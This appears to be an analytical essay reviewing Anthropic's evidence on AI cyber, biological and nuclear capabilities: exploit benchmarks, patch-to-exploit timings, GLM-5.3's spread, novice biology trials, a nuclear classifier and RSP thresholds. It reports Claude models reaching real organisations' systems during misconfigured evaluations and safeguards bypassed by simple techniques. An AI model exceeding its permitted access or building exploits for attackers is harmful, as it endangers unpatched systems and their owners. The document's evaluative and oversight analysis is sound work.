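ExploitGym covers much more software, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. It comes from four universities and research institutes, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to retrieve a secret by running code that the target should forbid. A second model judges whether the first used the intended flaw. The security defences are off in the main test.

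Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if other routes to the secret count. The benchmark's authors told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can lead to code execution, so Mythos Preview solved roughly a quarter of the solvable tasks. Anthropic ran the trials of both Claude models, and Cheng and colleagues mention no outside check.

The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 with 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The model has an hour to find a contract's flaw and steal from a simulated copy. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds from contracts that attackers robbed after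 the models' training data ended.

They then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the average profit was $109 per exploit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000.

Anthropic's rerun in May 2026 used 12 thefts that happened after 1 January, later than any tested model's training data. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, with eight tries at each. It took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated amount taken by Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months. For earlier models they cite a doubling time of 1.1 months, though the original study gave 1.3.

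These doubling times are a poor measure of skill. The amount taken depends mainly on how much money each contract held, and in the 2025 test two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the total. The number of contracts a model can exploit is a better measure. Anthropic has released the dataset and the testing software, so outsiders can at least repeat the test.

### From patch to exploit

All three benchmarks use old flaws, and so do many real attackers. An N-day is a public vulnerability that has a patch but remains open on devices that have not installed it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' devices. During that time, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the patch fixed. This used to require expert work and often took weeks. A 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that attackers took a month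 or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far Claude could shorten this. They started with 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each, Claude received the code changes, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and no description of the flaw. It had to first write an input that crashed only the old version, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach.

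The second part of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft disclosed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the model had to work from the compiled program, code automatically reconstructed from it, and Microsoft's short public notice. The model started with an ordinary user's access to a test machine and had to gain full control of it. The researchers reran each submission on a fresh machine, and another model checked for cheating.

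| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, came fairly close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but was far behind at building exploits. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the team gave the models 50 tries at each Firefox crash, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on one.

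Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive it. For that first exploit, the update was still 18 days away.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and SecurityWeek reported that all eight took 18 hours. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to send a patch to 90 percent of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have working exploits while most machines were still unpatched. Defenders would have had little warning from Microsoft's ratings, which listed 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated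 unlikely to be exploited.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. The public Claude models were tested with their safeguards off, so customers could not necessarily get the same results. The times count only the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, which makes the models look faster than they typically were.

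The post's conclusion goes further than its evidence. It claims that a lone operator with no special expertise can turn a month's patches into working exploits in one afternoon for a few thousand dollars. In the Windows test, the model exploited 8 of 21 flaws over 18 hours for $15,700, using a setup that specialists had built. A lone operator also could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview in June 2026. The basic finding holds without the exaggeration, since even exploits that took a few days would be ready before patches are usually installed.

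### Tests by outsiders

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI found that several published comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and gave this as a reason some people had said the two models were equally good.

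The index is only partly independent of Anthropic, because much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, and Anthropic ran its own models on all three. The other large contribution came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs its own tests on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI reports that on another AISI network, called Cooling Tower, it also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. These results are the best outside evidence that the model can do more than write exploits for flaws it is given.

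Claude models have also accidentally reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured cyber evaluations. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure alongside similar disclosures from OpenAI and independent researchers.

### Has the ability spread?

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Models that could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview became widely available sooner than that.

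On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and delayed its full release by two weeks for safety work because it considered the model so capable. Z.ai then published the model's weights, the files anyone needs to run it on their own computers, under what *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies as the permissive MIT licence.

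In the Frontier Red Team post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

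Anthropic was judging a competitor that had released its model openly, while Anthropic had restricted its own, but other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.3's abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which ranked it as the most cyber-capable model with public weights. Irregular, the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic in 2025, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 therefore seems close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but there is less evidence that it can match Mythos Preview in a whole attack.

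The timing fits the results for Z.ai's previous model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer on longer attacks to Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If an open model matched Mythos Preview four to seven months after its release, it would arrive between August and November 2026.

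How much damage this has done is less clear. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and Z.ai launched a service that uses it to scan code for flaws. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, pointed out that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he saw this as a reason not to ban open models. But the weights had been public for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

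## Biology, nuclear weapons, and the link to system cards and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has to estimate the danger of biological weapons indirectly, using substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and ordinary laboratory work. A program can check whether an exploit works, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

### From exam questions to the laboratory

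Anthropic's September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* explains why the company worries about biology in particular. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles. Much of the information online is contradictory or wrong, and a website can't help when an experiment fails, but a capable model might. Anthropic considers a biological attack of this kind unlikely but potentially catastrophic.

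By then Claude was outscoring virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, even though each expert answered questions in their own speciality. But a high score doesn't show that the model would be useful to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, so measuring uplift takes trials with people.

In several such trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use Claude with its safeguards removed, while the rest had only the internet. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

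Carrying out a plan also takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is ready. If this is a large barrier, a better plan matters less. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory, and those with Claude did no better than the others. However, everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think. This is weak evidence, because the pilot was small and the procedures were fairly basic. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

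### A trial with 153 novices

That study is almost certainly the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), since both organisations funded it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them either to use only the internet or to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction through tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

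Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models gave no significant advantage on this main measure.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on most other measures. In growing cells, the first core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the main one, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated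 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

Part of the explanation is that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The results for tacit knowledge were mixed. Growing cells was easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, as in Anthropic's pilot, but cloning and producing the virus were much harder.

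The planning trials and the laboratory trial tested different things, so they contradict each other less directly than they may appear to. Anthropic asked people how they would acquire a weapon, while Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested what people could do with them. Still, a large advantage in planning did not carry over to finished laboratory work, so the planning results alone are weak evidence of how many more people could make a weapon.

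Newer models may help more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports better results in a trial where people wrote laboratory protocols for a difficult but published virus. In a separate test, Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts at designing biological sequences. Both tests again involved only written or computer-based work, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested whether beginners benefit.

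### Why Anthropic adopted ASL-3

Anthropic introduced its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Opus 4 in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began. They include classifiers that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous content as it appears. They also include security measures against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers.

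Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had to treat a model as having this ability unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out this ability for Opus 4 and described ASL-3 as a precaution.

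Under that rule, the planning trials were enough. The result from Hong and colleagues makes it less likely that Opus 4 was a serious danger in a beginner's hands, but its estimate allows for more than a doubling of success, so it would hardly have ruled that danger out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reached a similar conclusion. It found no strong evidence in the labs' tests that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but judged that Anthropic was largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible.

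Anthropic has kept this approach for later models. In the Mythos Preview card, it says it is hard to be confident whether the model passes the equivalent threshold, but it applies the protections anyway.

Anthropic's handling of the higher threshold, which covers weapons more destructive than any seen before, is easier to criticise. Until May 2026, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" capable teams develop such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make such teams more productive in general. It said it had always meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably change the wording. The new test is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor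 chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give such teams significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

The explanation is reasonable, because a test that any useful research assistant would fail cannot distinguish dangerous models from the rest. But Anthropic rewrote the threshold when its models had arguably crossed the old one, and outsiders must trust the company's account of what it had meant to tell whether it clarified the threshold or weakened it.

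The protections also had a large gap, because for eleven months the biological classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap, though the estimate was still no higher than "low".

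### Turning nuclear secrets into a filter

For nuclear weapons, Anthropic could not write a good test by itself because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the results on the blog in August 2025.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about building nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list's security classification low enough to share it with Anthropic, whose Policy and Safeguards teams used it to build a classifier that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

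The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts. It used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of them, some harmful and some not. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

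The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that they would be rare in real use. Those percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so at most a few hundred were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred could, by luck, flag none of them. In real use, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless, so that classifier would raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

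The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately alarming prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. This was a useful blind test, but a real attacker would probably be more careful. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations. It planned to share the method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

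### What each document is for

Readers can find Anthropic's evidence about dangerous capabilities in three places, and the company has different obligations for each.

| Document | When Anthropic publishes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | With each major model release | One model's abilities and safety tests, and how it changes the risk assessment |
| Risk report | Every three to six months | All publicly released models and some internal ones, the protections in place, and the overall risk |
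| Blog post | When it chooses | What it chooses |

The RSP sets reporting requirements that don't apply to the blog. It has required risk reports since February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) specifies much of their content, including evidence about what the models can do, how well the protections work, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also disclose where it has removed material from the public version. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, usually in the system card.

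Anthropic can divide its evidence about a single model among several documents, as it did with Opus 4.6. The claim that got the most attention, about 500 zero-days, appeared in a blog post on the day of release. According to Anthropic, the system card dealt with a different danger, AI that automates AI research, and said it was becoming difficult to rule out the relevant threshold with confidence. Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model on 10 February, and its first full risk report, published later that month, also covered Opus 4.6.

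With Mythos Preview, the blog post and the system card were more closely connected. Seven of the about 245 pages in the card, dated 7 April 2026, are about hacking, and they include the Frontier Red Team's results on Cybench, CyberGym and the Firefox test. Anthropic says it restricted the model because of its hacking abilities, and refers readers to the technical post published on red.anthropic.com with the release for a detailed account of them. Much of the public evidence for one of the company's most important release decisions was therefore in a blog post, which has no required contents.

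### No threshold for hacking

This is partly a result of how the RSP treats hacking. The 2025 version set thresholds with required protections for biological weapons, but only listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more investigation. Anthropic promised to test models for cyber abilities, document important results, and consider releasing models with advanced cyber abilities in phases. It did not say what level of ability would trigger further measures or what those measures would be, partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

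The February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not add a cyber threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in mid-November, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. The thresholds no longer include nuclear and radiological weapons, so the policy now sets no specific level for the danger that the nuclear classifier addresses.

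Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The criticism it describes concerns a race towards AI that can build itself, not hacking.

The argument for leaving hacking out is that the policy is meant for the worst outcomes. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its separate definition for legal compliance includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. A large cyberattack could plausibly meet the second definition while falling far short of the first.

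The August 2026 risk report followed the RSP. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's threat models as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the omission of cyber threats odd. Mowshowitz understood the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice.

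Anthropic seems to agree when it comes to regulation. Its June 2026 proposal for a law on advanced AI would require developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency (Anthropic, 2026). The four categories include offensive cyber operations and biological weapons. Anthropic was asking for a legal duty that its own main safety policy did not impose.

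Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was therefore voluntary. A footnote in the system card says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect five days before the card's date, clarified that Anthropic could pause development or take similar measures even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which also resembles the phased release that the policy's 2025 version suggested considering.

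The choice counts in Anthropic's favour, since no rule forced it to give up general sales of its most capable model. But the lack of a rule also means that the RSP contains no criteria for when Anthropic could release a model with the same abilities to everyone. For biology, outsiders can at least compare Anthropic's decisions with a written threshold and notice when the wording changes.

### Who checks the evidence

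Bruce Schneier and David Lie's complaint about a "highlight reel" applies beyond hacking. Anthropic decides which tests to run, which results to publish and which documents to put them in. An accurate result can still mislead if less convenient ones stay private.

One reply is that others test the models too. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it to outside groups, including government organisations, to examine risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of control. Governments also know things about attackers that a company does not. Independent tests of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities broadly supported Anthropic's main claim. If the laboratory trial that Anthropic helped fund is the study by Hong and colleagues, its result made Anthropic's models look less dangerous than the planning trials had.

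Outside review of the risk reports goes further because reviewers can examine Anthropic's reasoning as well as the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on automated research. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied non-public evidence, including an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR also had a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

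But METR reviewed neither the biology section nor the hacking claims on the blog. The RSP requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether those conditions apply. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand a review, but it did not request a review of the August report. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time.

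In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders meant to have access similar to an employee's. They could see results before Anthropic decides what to publish, which neither a benchmark nor a review of a finished report allows. If they are also free to report what Anthropic left out, that would answer much of the criticism, including for hacking, where the RSP requires little.
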